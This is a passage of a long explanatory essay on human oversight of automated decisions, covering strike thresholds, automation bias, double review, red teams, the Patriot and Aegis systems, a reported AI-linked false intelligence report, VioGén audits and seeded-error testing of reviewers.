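When there is too little time to judge a case properly, people can still decide in advance how to handle cases like it. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that overriding individual decisions in real time cannot be the main safeguard in combat.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or drones then spot one that may be harmless or may be carrying explosives. Santoro disputes the usual claim that only a human on the spot can read the context, such as how the van is moving and what is nearby. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a developer can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for a life-and-death decision.

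Someone also has to weigh missed threats against dead civilians. Santoro wants doctrine and rules of engagement to settle this before the fighting, because operators under pressure will not settle it consistently. In the simplest version, the rule is to strike only if

probability that the van is a threat > harm of a wrongful strike / (harm of a wrongful strike + harm of a missed threat)

If commanders consider a wrongful strike four times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. An operator who privately considers them equally bad would strike at any probability above 50%. Setting the threshold beforehand lets others challenge it and gives every van the same protection.

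The rule depends on an accurate probability, though. ARI notes that systems trained on data from one place can give wrong answers with high confidence in another. Maven's image recognition had learned from Middle Eastern data and was not useful in Ukraine until its training included satellite images from there. Judging beforehand therefore also means testing where the system works and not using it elsewhere. ARI proposes that before the military buys a system, its developer should document how it fails, where it has passed its tests and where nobody should use it.

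The main objection is that a decision made beforehand can't account for facts that emerge later. A child may climb out of the van, or a nearby patrol may radio that it knows the driver. Santoro considers a related objection, that combat is too varied for any dataset to cover. He answers that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect one person under extreme pressure to do better.

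This is convincing when the operator has no more information than the system, the case he has in mind, but less so when she has her own source, such as the patrol's radio call. His answer also overlooks that she needs good reason to believe the van is a threat before she fires, but may only need to notice that something doesn't fit to hold fire. ARI cites research in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit, a mistake few people would make.

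Commanders could set the threshold for a strike in advance and let the operator veto a strike, but not order one that the rules forbid. The operator would sometimes veto a strike on a real threat, so commanders would need to decide how many missed threats they could accept. With four seconds to decide and no information of her own, she would probably catch few mistaken strikes.

Santoro would still keep people at the controls, but have them watch for signs that the whole system is failing. This is also hard. Most of the students in the Berlin experiment who had only been warned about their aid missed the first fault it overlooked. But a gradual failure may leave minutes or hours to respond, and simple statistics can help. If the system normally flags two vans in 100 but flags nine today, a commander can suspend it without judging any single van.

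If the judgement is made at an earlier stage, the people who make it should bear some of the blame. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply these distinctions to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy and deploy it. In the white van case, investigators would need to know who chose the 80% threshold, what tests they had seen, and whether those tests covered the place where the system was used.

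## What must the organisation around the operator provide?

Suppose Jonas does open the payslip, sees that the software has misread it, and clicks "refuse" anyway. His manager counts files per hour, justifying an override takes two minutes, and the last colleague who overrode the software had to explain herself in front of the whole team. Better prompts or training won't help, because he already knows the right answer.

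### What it takes to disagree

Jonas needs to be able to override the software in practice. The Polish employment advisers had formal authority to do this, but some of their managers prohibited it. If a manager has to sign off whenever Jonas wants to approve a case that the software recommends refusing, he can only suggest approval, and the tenant waits longer for the rent money.

Operators also need targets that don't reward speed alone. Marta takes 40 seconds to check a file properly, so she can finish 90 an hour. If the office demands 120, she has to skim some of them. She might check 80 properly and spend ten seconds on each of the other 40, skipping the payslips even though nobody told her to.

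The penalties for mistakes also affect when reviewers override the software. Suppose Jonas only wants to avoid blame. If his manager treats wrong overrides and wrong acceptances alike, he overrides whenever he thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings nine times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, he waits until he is 90% sure the software is wrong. He might be that sure about a clean payslip, but on a poor scan he would follow the software and refuse a tenant who he thinks probably qualifies. Removing all blame for wrong overrides would also be a mistake, because it would give reviewers like Piotr a reason to override at random.

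The organisation must also ensure that the evidence reaches the reviewer. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, investigators found two central failures: people missed an intelligence analyst's note that the target was a school, and systems did not exchange information. An officer with plenty of time and full authority could still have approved the strike if his screen didn't show the note.

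Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. In the housing office, tenants who lose their allowance may appeal, but those who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain. Jonas will therefore hear about some wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful approvals, unless someone rechecks a sample of all refusals and approvals.

The organisation also needs someone to look at the complaints together. The policy brief by Kahn and colleagues describes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system did not use AI, but people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. Theft could explain missing money at one branch, but when hundreds of branches have the same problem, faulty software is a much better explanation. An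 organisation that treats every complaint as a separate case can miss that.

### Accountable for what?

Employers often respond to careless review by making the reviewer accountable. Whether this works seems to depend on what he has to account for.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias among students in a simulated flight. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response speed or for keeping a symbol on its target did not reduce these errors.

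Counting files per hour makes Jonas accountable for speed, a kind of accountability that, on this evidence, doesn't help. The office could instead pick a few of his files at random each week and ask him to show which document settled each one. He should know in advance that this will happen, but not which files will be picked. The selection has to include files on which he agreed with the software, because if his manager asks only about overrides, agreeing is the easiest way to avoid questions.

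The result may not carry over fully to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect on their errors. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps most professionals already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them feel. Or careful pilots may simply describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling didn't cause the checking.

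### When does a second reviewer help?

Another common remedy is to add a second person. *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), by Mosier and colleagues, tested professional pilots and found no clear protection from having a second pilot in the cockpit. Skitka's experiment with students had a similar result.

This is less surprising given that both pilots watch the same displays and talk to each other. Once one of them says "fire in engine 1", the other has heard a diagnosis before forming their own.

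The arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Marta misses ten of the software's 50 errors, or 20%. Suppose her colleague Lena is just as good, and the office has both of them review every file. Then

chance that both miss an error = chance that Marta misses it × chance that Lena misses it when Marta has

If Lena's mistakes are independent of Marta's, she misses 20% of the errors that Marta missed, so together they miss 20% × 20%, or 4%. If the same cue misled both of them, Lena will miss nearly everything that Marta missed. Together they will still miss nearly 20% of the errors, and the office will have paid a second salary for almost no improvement.

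Lena must therefore not see Marta's answer or the software's. If she sees Marta's, she has a new recommendation from someone she trusts. If she sees the software's, the same recommendation can influence both women, even if they work separately. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches has this weakness.

Hiding the answers is necessary but may not be enough, because some files are hard for everyone. Suppose ten of the 50 errors involve poor scans, and each woman misses 80% of those ten but only 5% of the other 40. Each still misses 20% overall.

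| How Lena reviews | Errors that both miss, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| She sees an answer and follows it wherever Marta was misled | 10 |
| She sees no answer, and all the errors are equally hard to catch | 2 |
| She sees no answer, but ten of the errors involve poor scans | 6.5 |

With the poor scans, the two of them together miss 13% of the errors, about three times what multiplying their individual miss rates would give. A third reviewer with the same scans would add little. The office would do better to give Lena different evidence, such as the bank statement instead of the payslip, since a smudge on one document doesn't make the other harder to read.

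The office also has to decide what to do when the two disagree with each other or with the software. Suppose each of them gives the wrong answer on 2% of the 950 files the software gets right. At least one of them will differ from the software on about 38 of those files. If any dissent automatically overturned the recommendation, the office would reverse about 38 correct decisions to fix 40 to 48 wrong ones. It makes more sense to treat a disagreement as a reason to review the file again, as the German screening programme does when it sends a suspicious mammogram to a conference.

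Independent double review takes twice as many people, so a busy office might keep it for refusals. It could also make each reviewer a little less careful, because she knows someone else will check. If that raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, the two would both miss 9% of the errors, even if their mistakes were unrelated. That's still much better than the 20% missed by one careful reviewer, but the office can't assume it will get the 4% that two careful reviewers would miss.

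### Challenging a recommendation to use force

A government deciding whether to go to war is judging a single case, and its advisers usually know each other's views. Some researchers therefore propose a "challenge function", a standing requirement that someone question the assumptions behind recommendations, including those an AI system helped produce. The challenge can come from a colleague whose job is to dissent, a separate "red team" that attacks the plan, or outside reviewers.

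Britain already has versions of this. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised flawed intelligence and groupthink, the Ministry of Defence wrote *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook on how to make a "reasonable challenge" to a plan. In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses red teams and wargames to test assumptions. Neither was designed for AI recommendations, but extending them seems straightforward. The red team would have to receive the underlying intelligence and write its own assessment before reading the machine's, for the same reason that Lena mustn't see the software's answer.

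An American intelligence research programme called REASON is developing an AI system that looks for weaknesses and overlooked evidence in analysts' reports. Such a system could challenge recommendations inexpensively, without the career worries that might hold a person back. But if it was trained on much the same data as the system that made the original recommendation, it may miss the same things.

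The best-known weakness of assigned dissent is that it becomes a ritual. If a red team objects to every plan, the minister learns nothing about this plan from its objection. She can note in the minutes that a challenge took place and go ahead. Like Jonas's log, the minutes are then weak evidence that anyone considered the decision carefully. A dissenter who is also allowed to agree after examining a plan is more useful, because her objection then suggests a problem with that particular plan.

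A red team's distance from the decision also matters. Leaders can ignore a team that is too far away, while one that is too close starts to share their assumptions. The team also needs a leader who wants to hear bad news, and the organisation's structure can't guarantee that.

Challengers can be wrong, too. In 1976, a group of outside experts known as Team B disputed the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength, and the agency eventually revised them. Historians have since criticised Team B for exaggerating the threat. Before the 2003 invasion, a Pentagon office supplied alternative intelligence on Iraq. Douglas Feith, the official responsible, defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin said the office had manipulated intelligence to support the policy the administration already preferred. If leaders choose who challenges the evidence, they may choose someone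 who will support the conclusion they want.

The case for a challenge function rests mostly on history and common sense. A useful study would test whether red teams catch planted errors in AI-assisted assessments more often than ordinary staff do, and how many sound assessments the red teams reject.

### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army used Patriot and the US Navy used Aegis, two air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. The systems offer similar levels of automation. The crew can identify each radar contact by hand, let the system pick out threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the system fire unless someone stops it.

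The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators further reason to trust it. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down the British Tornado and another friendly aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the wrong target.

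The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures in its review. It faulted the displays and the software, but also the protocols and the operating philosophy, which it considered a poor fit for the mission. A default that makes sense against ballistic missiles can be disastrous when friendly aircraft are in the sky.

The Navy tended to rely on human judgement. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact and can do it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment that sends the signal prompting an aircraft to identify itself as friendly may be malfunctioning.

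Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

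The comparison doesn't establish that the Army trusted its system too much and the Navy too little, because it rests on a handful of accidents in different wars and nobody knows how many mistakes each approach prevented. The Navy's training manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned.

The comparison does show that operators of very similar machines can behave quite differently, depending on the default mode, the training and whom the organisation expects to be right. The Vincennes incident also shows that having several people involved gives little protection if they all expect an attack. At least one of them needed to read the aircraft's altitude without knowing what the others believed.

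### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026).

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's story in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

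Officials treated the report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the chatbot had played a part in it and made a mistake, and they called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

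CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The details may therefore change, and "almost started a war" is one person's judgement.

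If the story is right, people were in the loop at every step. An analyst wrote the report, officers read it and commanders planned the operation. But the officers didn't know they were relying on a machine, so they could not guard against relying on it too much.

The standard format made this worse. It helps readers find the conclusion and the evidence, but they also take it as a sign of quality, because producing such a document used to require an analyst's work. Now that a chatbot can produce the same layout in seconds, a guess looks identical to a careful assessment. The analyst's second use of AI added no evidence, but it may have done as much harm as the first because it made a chatbot's answer look like an intelligence report.

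Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology also puts more pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may scrutinise it less. One source said the ship was not an isolated case.

### What a label would have changed

The obvious remedy is to label where each part of a report comes from. A useful label would have distinguished a chatbot that fixed the spelling from one that identified the cargo. A note at the bottom saying "prepared with the help of AI" would have been better than nothing, but it would have covered both cases.

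| Part of the report | Origin | What a reader could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| What the manifest lists | Information from the command's Pacific branch | Compare it with the original manifest |
| What the material is | A chatbot's conclusion from the manifest, open sources and signals intelligence | Ask a specialist in nuclear components |
| Wording and layout | A chatbot, working from the analyst's findings | Compare it with those findings |

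The entry for the material matters most because it would have shown officers that the claim behind the whole operation was a machine's inference. They might then have called a specialist before anyone sent up aircraft. Officials did eventually look more closely, but the published accounts don't explain why, and it would be unwise to count on that happening again.

A label would not have told them the chatbot was wrong. If nearly every report eventually carries one, readers will get used to it, as they do with security warnings. Some may also dismiss a correct report because a machine helped to write it. It would therefore help to state whether a person has checked each important claim, and against which document.

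Labels also have to stay attached when information is passed on. A commander may read a summary of a summary, and the label can be lost in each rewriting. If two agencies repeat the same chatbot's conclusion without saying so, a reader will think that two sources confirm each other. Marta and Lena had the same problem, but here nobody can see that both answers came from the same place. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in the systems surrounding nuclear weapons may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A rule that only humans may order a launch doesn't address this, since a human can give the order because of a machine's mistake.

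American officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies currently use different tools under inconsistent instructions. There is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in an operation.

### The moral crumple zone

The analyst does not bear all the blame for the affair of the Chinese ship. They relied on a chatbot to answer a question about nuclear components and, it seems, did not check the answer well enough, but others decided to spread these tools through the military without common rules for verification.

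Elish's term for people in this position, the moral crumple zone, comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that operators with little control over a system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, but that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it at the operator's expense.

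One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. As Kahn and colleagues describe the accident, ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, although a computer was warning them. These were serious mistakes, but the crew had not chosen the alerts or the automation they worked with. The flight management system had presented them with a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand, and years of reliable automation had given pilots little practice in handling an aircraft in trouble.

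Blame can also move in the other direction. After the strike on the Iranian school, critics quickly suspected AI. A few weeks later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign held humans responsible. Blaming "the AI" draws attention away from whoever chose to use it, but blaming "human error" can hide the same people if investigators stop at the person who missed the note and never ask who left the systems unconnected.

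It is fairer to ask who could have prevented the harm with the time, information and authority they had. If Jonas had the payslip on his screen, enough time to read it and a manager who accepts overrides, he should answer for a wrongful refusal. But if he had 30 seconds per file and faced a reprimand for overriding the recommendation, the manager who set those terms should answer for most of it.

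This is also how accountability differs from a crumple zone. The students in Skitka's experiment knew beforehand what they would have to account for, and they could act on it. An operator who learns after the accident that he was responsible for everything has no chance to do better, and he has a reason to keep quiet about the errors he notices. The office then loses the reports it needs to find out where the software fails.

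## How can an auditor tell whether judgement was exercised?

An auditor visits the housing office to find out whether Jonas reviews his files or just signs them. The office gives her a log that shows his sign-offs, how long he had each file open and how many recommendations he overrode.

As the identical log entries for Marta and Jonas showed, the auditor can't tell from sign-offs and times whether he looked at the payslip. The override rate is easy to misread, though it seems more promising because it concerns his decisions.

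### What 95% agreement can mean

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer goes through a questionnaire with the woman and marks each of 35 indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets.

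*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the risk level the system assigns in 95% of cases, a figure that comes from a 2014 study. Eticas, the algorithm-auditing organisation that published the audit, did not measure the figure itself, and the Spanish interior ministry never gave it the original data. Eticas concludes that officers are handing their decision over to the system. Its online summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, lists the figure among the most concerning findings, and the EDPS also cites it as an audit result. The figure predates a major revision of VioGén in 2019 and may not describe what officers do today.

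Even in 2014, the figure could have meant that officers accepted whatever appeared on the screen, that they thought about each case and agreed, or that some disagreed but kept quiet. The EDPS notes that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it.

VioGén's design allows two more readings of the agreement statistics. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a "high" rating should be "medium" has to leave it, and the statistics count her as agreeing. Officers also use judgement when they fill in the questionnaire, such as when deciding whether the man has shown signs of extreme jealousy. An officer who believes the woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present and get a higher level without overriding the system's rating.

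An auditor also can't tell from the time spent on a case whether the officer exercised judgement. Making a report takes at least a couple of hours, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), so a log would show hours of work even if the officer accepted the score in a second.

An auditor could look at what happened to the women instead. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). An investigator can ask what the officers knew when the score appeared. But the killing alone doesn't prove that they failed to think, since a careful officer can also underestimate the danger. Deaths are also rare, so they reveal few of the errors. The psychologist in charge of VioGén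 told AlgorithmWatch that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting.

Counting deaths can also mislead. A leaked document showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had been rated as low or unspecified risk. But about 94% of active cases in 2015 were in the two lowest categories, so most of the deaths would probably have fallen there even if the scores were random. The figure may be a reason to doubt that VioGén could predict killings, which it was not designed to do at the time, but it isn't evidence of how officers used the system.

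### Forty overrides each

Suppose the auditor can find out which overrides were right. Three reviewers, Ewa, Henrik and Olga, each decide the same 1,000 applications, and the software gets 50 of them wrong. Ewa and Henrik each override 40 recommendations, while Olga overrides only eight.

The only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. (With VioGén's five levels, an officer could replace one wrong answer with another.)

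| Reviewer | Agreement with the software | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa | 96% | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Henrik | 96% | 5 | 35 | 80 |
| Olga | 99.2% | 7 | 1 | 44 |

Like Marta and Piotr, Ewa and Henrik have the same override rate but very different results. The auditor can easily tell them apart by checking whether their overrides were right, because 87.5% of Ewa's were and 12.5% of Henrik's were.

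That check fails for Olga. Her overrides are also right 87.5% of the time, yet she let 43 of the 50 errors through, compared with 15 for Ewa. An auditor who examines only overrides will miss those errors because they are in files where she agreed with the software.

Real reviewers with similar agreement rates can also differ in how often they are right when they disagree with the AI. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, senior and junior residents both agreed with the AI on about 81% of readings. When they disagreed with it, the senior residents were right 37% of the time and the junior residents 33%. This gap is much smaller than the one between Ewa and Henrik, and in both groups the AI was right more often than the residents who disagreed with it.

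### Right nearly nine times in ten

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a study in which radiologists "overrode" an AI tool on about 2% of more than 32,000 scans, and says that nearly nine in ten of these overrides were right. This popular statistic seems to show human oversight working well.

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) summarises a study at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers compared radiologists' readings of 32,501 chest scans with the output of software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The two differed in 2.2% of cases. Specialists in chest radiology reviewed all of these and agreed with the original radiologist in 88.7%.

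Based on the published percentages, the radiologists reported a clot the software had missed in roughly 540 scans and dismissed one it had flagged in roughly 180. The specialists agreed with them in 89.8% of the first group and 85.6% of the second. The radiologists therefore wrongly dismissed about 26 real clots, but they found the 15% of all confirmed clots that the software had missed, which is good evidence that they did not simply copy its results.

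The study doesn't show how often the radiologists followed the software into an error. Specialists reviewed only the scans on which the two disagreed, so they would not have seen a clot that both missed among the roughly 29,000 scans that both called clear. The study's lead spokeswoman, the radiologist Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, put the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of clots they found, at 99.2%. That matches the result of counting all the scans that both called clear as correct. If one in 100 of those scans contained a clot, the sensitivity would be about 91%. Nothing suggests that the rate was that high, but automation bias would produce this kind of shared error.

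"Overrode" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted, which was cases where the radiologist's reading differed from the software's output. A radiologist who found the clot before looking at the output did not reject any advice. The patient benefits either way, but an auditor studying how people respond to wrong advice needs to separate these cases from those where the radiologist saw the output and rejected it.

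The number of correct overrides also depends on who decides what was correct. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that, in an earlier presentation of the same 32,501 scans, the software was right in 23% of the disagreements. In the published study, it was right in 11.3%.

The Northwell result may not hold at other hospitals. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiology reports with an AI's output for 3,316 patients with suspected embolism. The two agreed in about 97% of cases, almost as often as at Northwell, but this time the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The radiologists missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23.

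In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could use AI to look for fractures disagreed with it in 12.6% of 1,143 cases and were right in about 47% of those. Their overall accuracy was 93.4%, slightly below the AI's 94.1% alone. They missed more fractures than the AI but raised fewer false alarms. Whether their disagreements did more harm than good therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a fracture than to treat a healthy wrist.

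### Two measures of reliance

To judge how well someone uses advice, the auditor needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023):

relative AI reliance = first errors the operator corrects after right advice / all first errors followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers the operator keeps after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

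In the earlier example, Jonas answered first on 1,000 files and disagreed with the software on 140. The software was right on 95 of these, so if he switches to its answer on 76 of them, his relative AI reliance is 76/95, or 80%. He was right on the other 45, so if he keeps his answer on 36 of them, his relative self-reliance is 36/45, also 80%.

If he always adopted the software's answer, he would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. If he never changed his mind, the scores would be reversed. The auditor should report both scores, not just their average, which would be 50% in either case.

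Both measures require a recorded first judgement. If the software recommends "approve" and Jonas approves, his final answer doesn't show whether he already intended to approve or changed his mind. Both also require a known correct answer, because otherwise the auditor can count how often Jonas switched but not how often he should have.

Even with both, the measures leave out the five files on which Jonas and the software made the same mistake. The scores also describe how he works when he has to answer before seeing the recommendation. If the office normally shows it straight away, he may do worse in everyday work than in the audit.

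### Deciding a sample again

Blind re-decision is one way to find the correct answers. The office gives a random sample of finished files to an experienced reviewer who sees neither the software's recommendation nor the original decision. If her answer differs from the original, a third person settles the case. The sample must include files on which the original reviewer agreed with the software, because those files contain the 43 errors Olga missed.

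This method uses real errors, so it can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to look for. A hospital like those in the Northwell study could use it on scans that both the radiologist and the AI marked clear.

Re-deciding a sample of files is inefficient when errors are rare. Ewa left 15 errors among the 960 files on which she agreed with the software. If the office re-decides 100 of those files, it should expect to find one or two of the errors, with about a one-in-five chance of finding none. The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If she gets 2% of files wrong, about two of her disagreements will be her own errors, which is why the office needs the third person.

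The office can also give Jonas some of his old files again, without the recommendation. If he refused a tenant when the screen displayed "refuse" but approves her now, the software may have swayed him. But people also contradict themselves without software, so the office should include files he first decided without a recommendation and see how often he changes his mind on those.

### Planting a wrong recommendation

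With seeded errors, the auditor doesn't have to wait for the software to make a mistake. In the housing office, the procedure could work like this:

1. The auditor chooses closed files on which two experienced reviewers have independently reached the same answer, and changes the tenants' names.
2. In some files, she changes the recommendation but leaves the evidence alone. The payslip still shows €1,780, under the limit of €1,900, but the software displays "refuse" and gives the income as €1,980. In others, the software leaves out a second payslip.
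3. She keeps the correct recommendation in a comparable set of files, so that she can also see how often reviewers reject good advice.
4. The software mixes both sets into the normal queue, a few at a time and at all hours of the shift.
5. The reviewer decides as usual. The software records the decision but holds it, so that no letter goes out.
6. The software then tells the reviewer that the file was a test and shows which document settled it.

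For more than two decades, airports have used a method called threat image projection, which inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images of real bags. This lets supervisors track a screener's detection rate over thousands of bags, which they could not do with real bombs.

This resembles the missing second payslip more than the misread one, because the screener has to find something that the software hasn't pointed out.

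### How many seeded errors are enough?

If Marta misses a share p of seeded errors, the chance that she catches all of n is

(1 − p)^n

A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has a 0.95^60 chance, or about 4.6%, of catching all 60 seeded errors. The chance is even lower for a reviewer who misses more. So if Marta catches all 60, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below about 5%. When a reviewer has a clean record, the auditor can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tests.

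A single miss in 60 raises the upper limit on the true miss rate to about 8%. If Marta misses 12 of the 60 (20%), her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. That range distinguishes her from someone who misses nearly everything, but not from a colleague who misses 25%.

If one file in 100 contains a seeded error, Marta will see 60 seeded errors in 6,000 files, which take her about 67 hours to review. A police officer who assesses two women a week would need almost 60 years to see as many. In jobs with so few cases, the tests have to take place in training sessions, or the auditor has to combine the results of a whole team. Five tests for each of 12 officers can show how the team is doing, but very little about any one officer. An officer who passes all five could still have a miss rate of up to 45%.

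These calculations are also valid only if the seeded errors resemble the real ones. Testing Marta with sixty misread payslips doesn't show whether she would notice an overlooked document. In the Berlin experiments, students who had practised with one kind of failure did not necessarily catch another.

### Keeping the test away from real people

If Jonas accepts a seeded "refuse" and the hold fails, a real tenant could lose her rent money because of an audit. Closed files with changed names reduce this risk, because no open application depends on them. The office should also test the hold before the audit starts, keep a separate list of all seeded files, and have someone confirm each day that none has led to a letter or payment.

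Some workplaces should not plant errors in live work. A hospital can put archived mammograms with known outcomes into a test session, but it must not put a "normal" tag on a current patient's suspicious scan to see whether the radiologist notices. A false target in a live military system could get people killed before anyone cancelled it, so tests with false targets should be run in a simulator.

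Reviewers may also dismiss a real problem as a test. A screener who assumes that a gun on her screen is a test image could let a real one through. She therefore has to stop every bag with a suspected threat, and can treat the threat as a test only after the software confirms that it is one. Even then, she has to examine the bag again without the inserted image, since the bag could still contain something dangerous.

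### Reviewers who recognise the tests

Jonas may notice that test files have old dates, unusually clean scans or the same misread digit every time. He can then check those files carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny. His colleagues may also warn each other about test files they recognise, such as the one for a tenant called "Anna Example".

The auditor can check whether seeded errors are a fair test by comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch the real errors she finds through blind re-decision. If reviewers catch 95% of the seeded errors but only 60% of the real ones, the seeded errors are either too easy to catch or too easy to recognise as tests. Retiring each test file after a few uses helps, as does copying errors the software has recently made.

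Reviewers can also change their behaviour without recognising any particular test. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss more targets when the targets are rare. If the software makes one error in 1,000 files and the auditor adds ten more, reviewers meet errors 11 times as often and may become more alert. That is good for the tenants, but the measured miss rate may understate the rate in an office that doesn't run such tests.

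### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeded errors are hard to use on predictions of risk because an auditor can't be sure which predictions are wrong. An auditor can check a tenant's eligibility against a payslip, but no document shows whether a man will attack his wife again. Even the outcome doesn't fully settle the question, because police protection may have prevented an attack.

An auditor can test how much the recommendation influences officers' decisions. She could give a group of officers the same fictional interview, but show half of them, chosen at random, an AI score of "low" and the others a score of "medium". The officers may choose any level. If 30% of the first half and 80% of the second choose medium or higher, the displayed score has changed the answer of at least half the officers. Some influence is reasonable because a good score carries information, but the two groups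 should differ much less if officers rely mainly on the interview.

The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so even a reviewer who thinks independently may be weighing something other than the applicant's case.

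### What the office does with the results

If Jonas loses his bonus whenever he misses a planted error, his safest strategy is to override every recommendation that looks slightly odd. He will miss fewer errors, but he will also refuse more tenants who qualify, or approve more who don't. The office would detect this from his results on the test files with correct recommendations, provided it gives those files equal weight.

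Punishing reviewers for missing seeded errors also encourages them to share what they know about the tests, and it can penalise the wrong person. If the whole team misses twice as many seeded errors in the last hour of a shift, the office should shorten the shift or lower the targets. If everyone misses the second payslip, the designers should change the screen. The office should tell staff that it runs tests and who sees the scores, but not which files are tests.

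An individual's test results must eventually have consequences. If Jonas has legible payslips, enough time and further training, and still accepts most of 60 seeded errors, he should not be deciding whether people can pay their rent. If he has taken only five tests and failed three, he can fairly ask for more tests before facing consequences.

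## When does protecting independent judgement make decisions worse?

A safeguard may help Jonas catch nearly all of the software's errors only by making him doubt everything, so he also rejects correct recommendations and tenants suffer from his mistakes instead. When he and the software disagree, the software is right about two times in three, so encouraging him to stand by his own answer adds errors unless he has a specific reason to think a file is an exception. The more accurate the software is compared with him, the more errors this encouragement adds.

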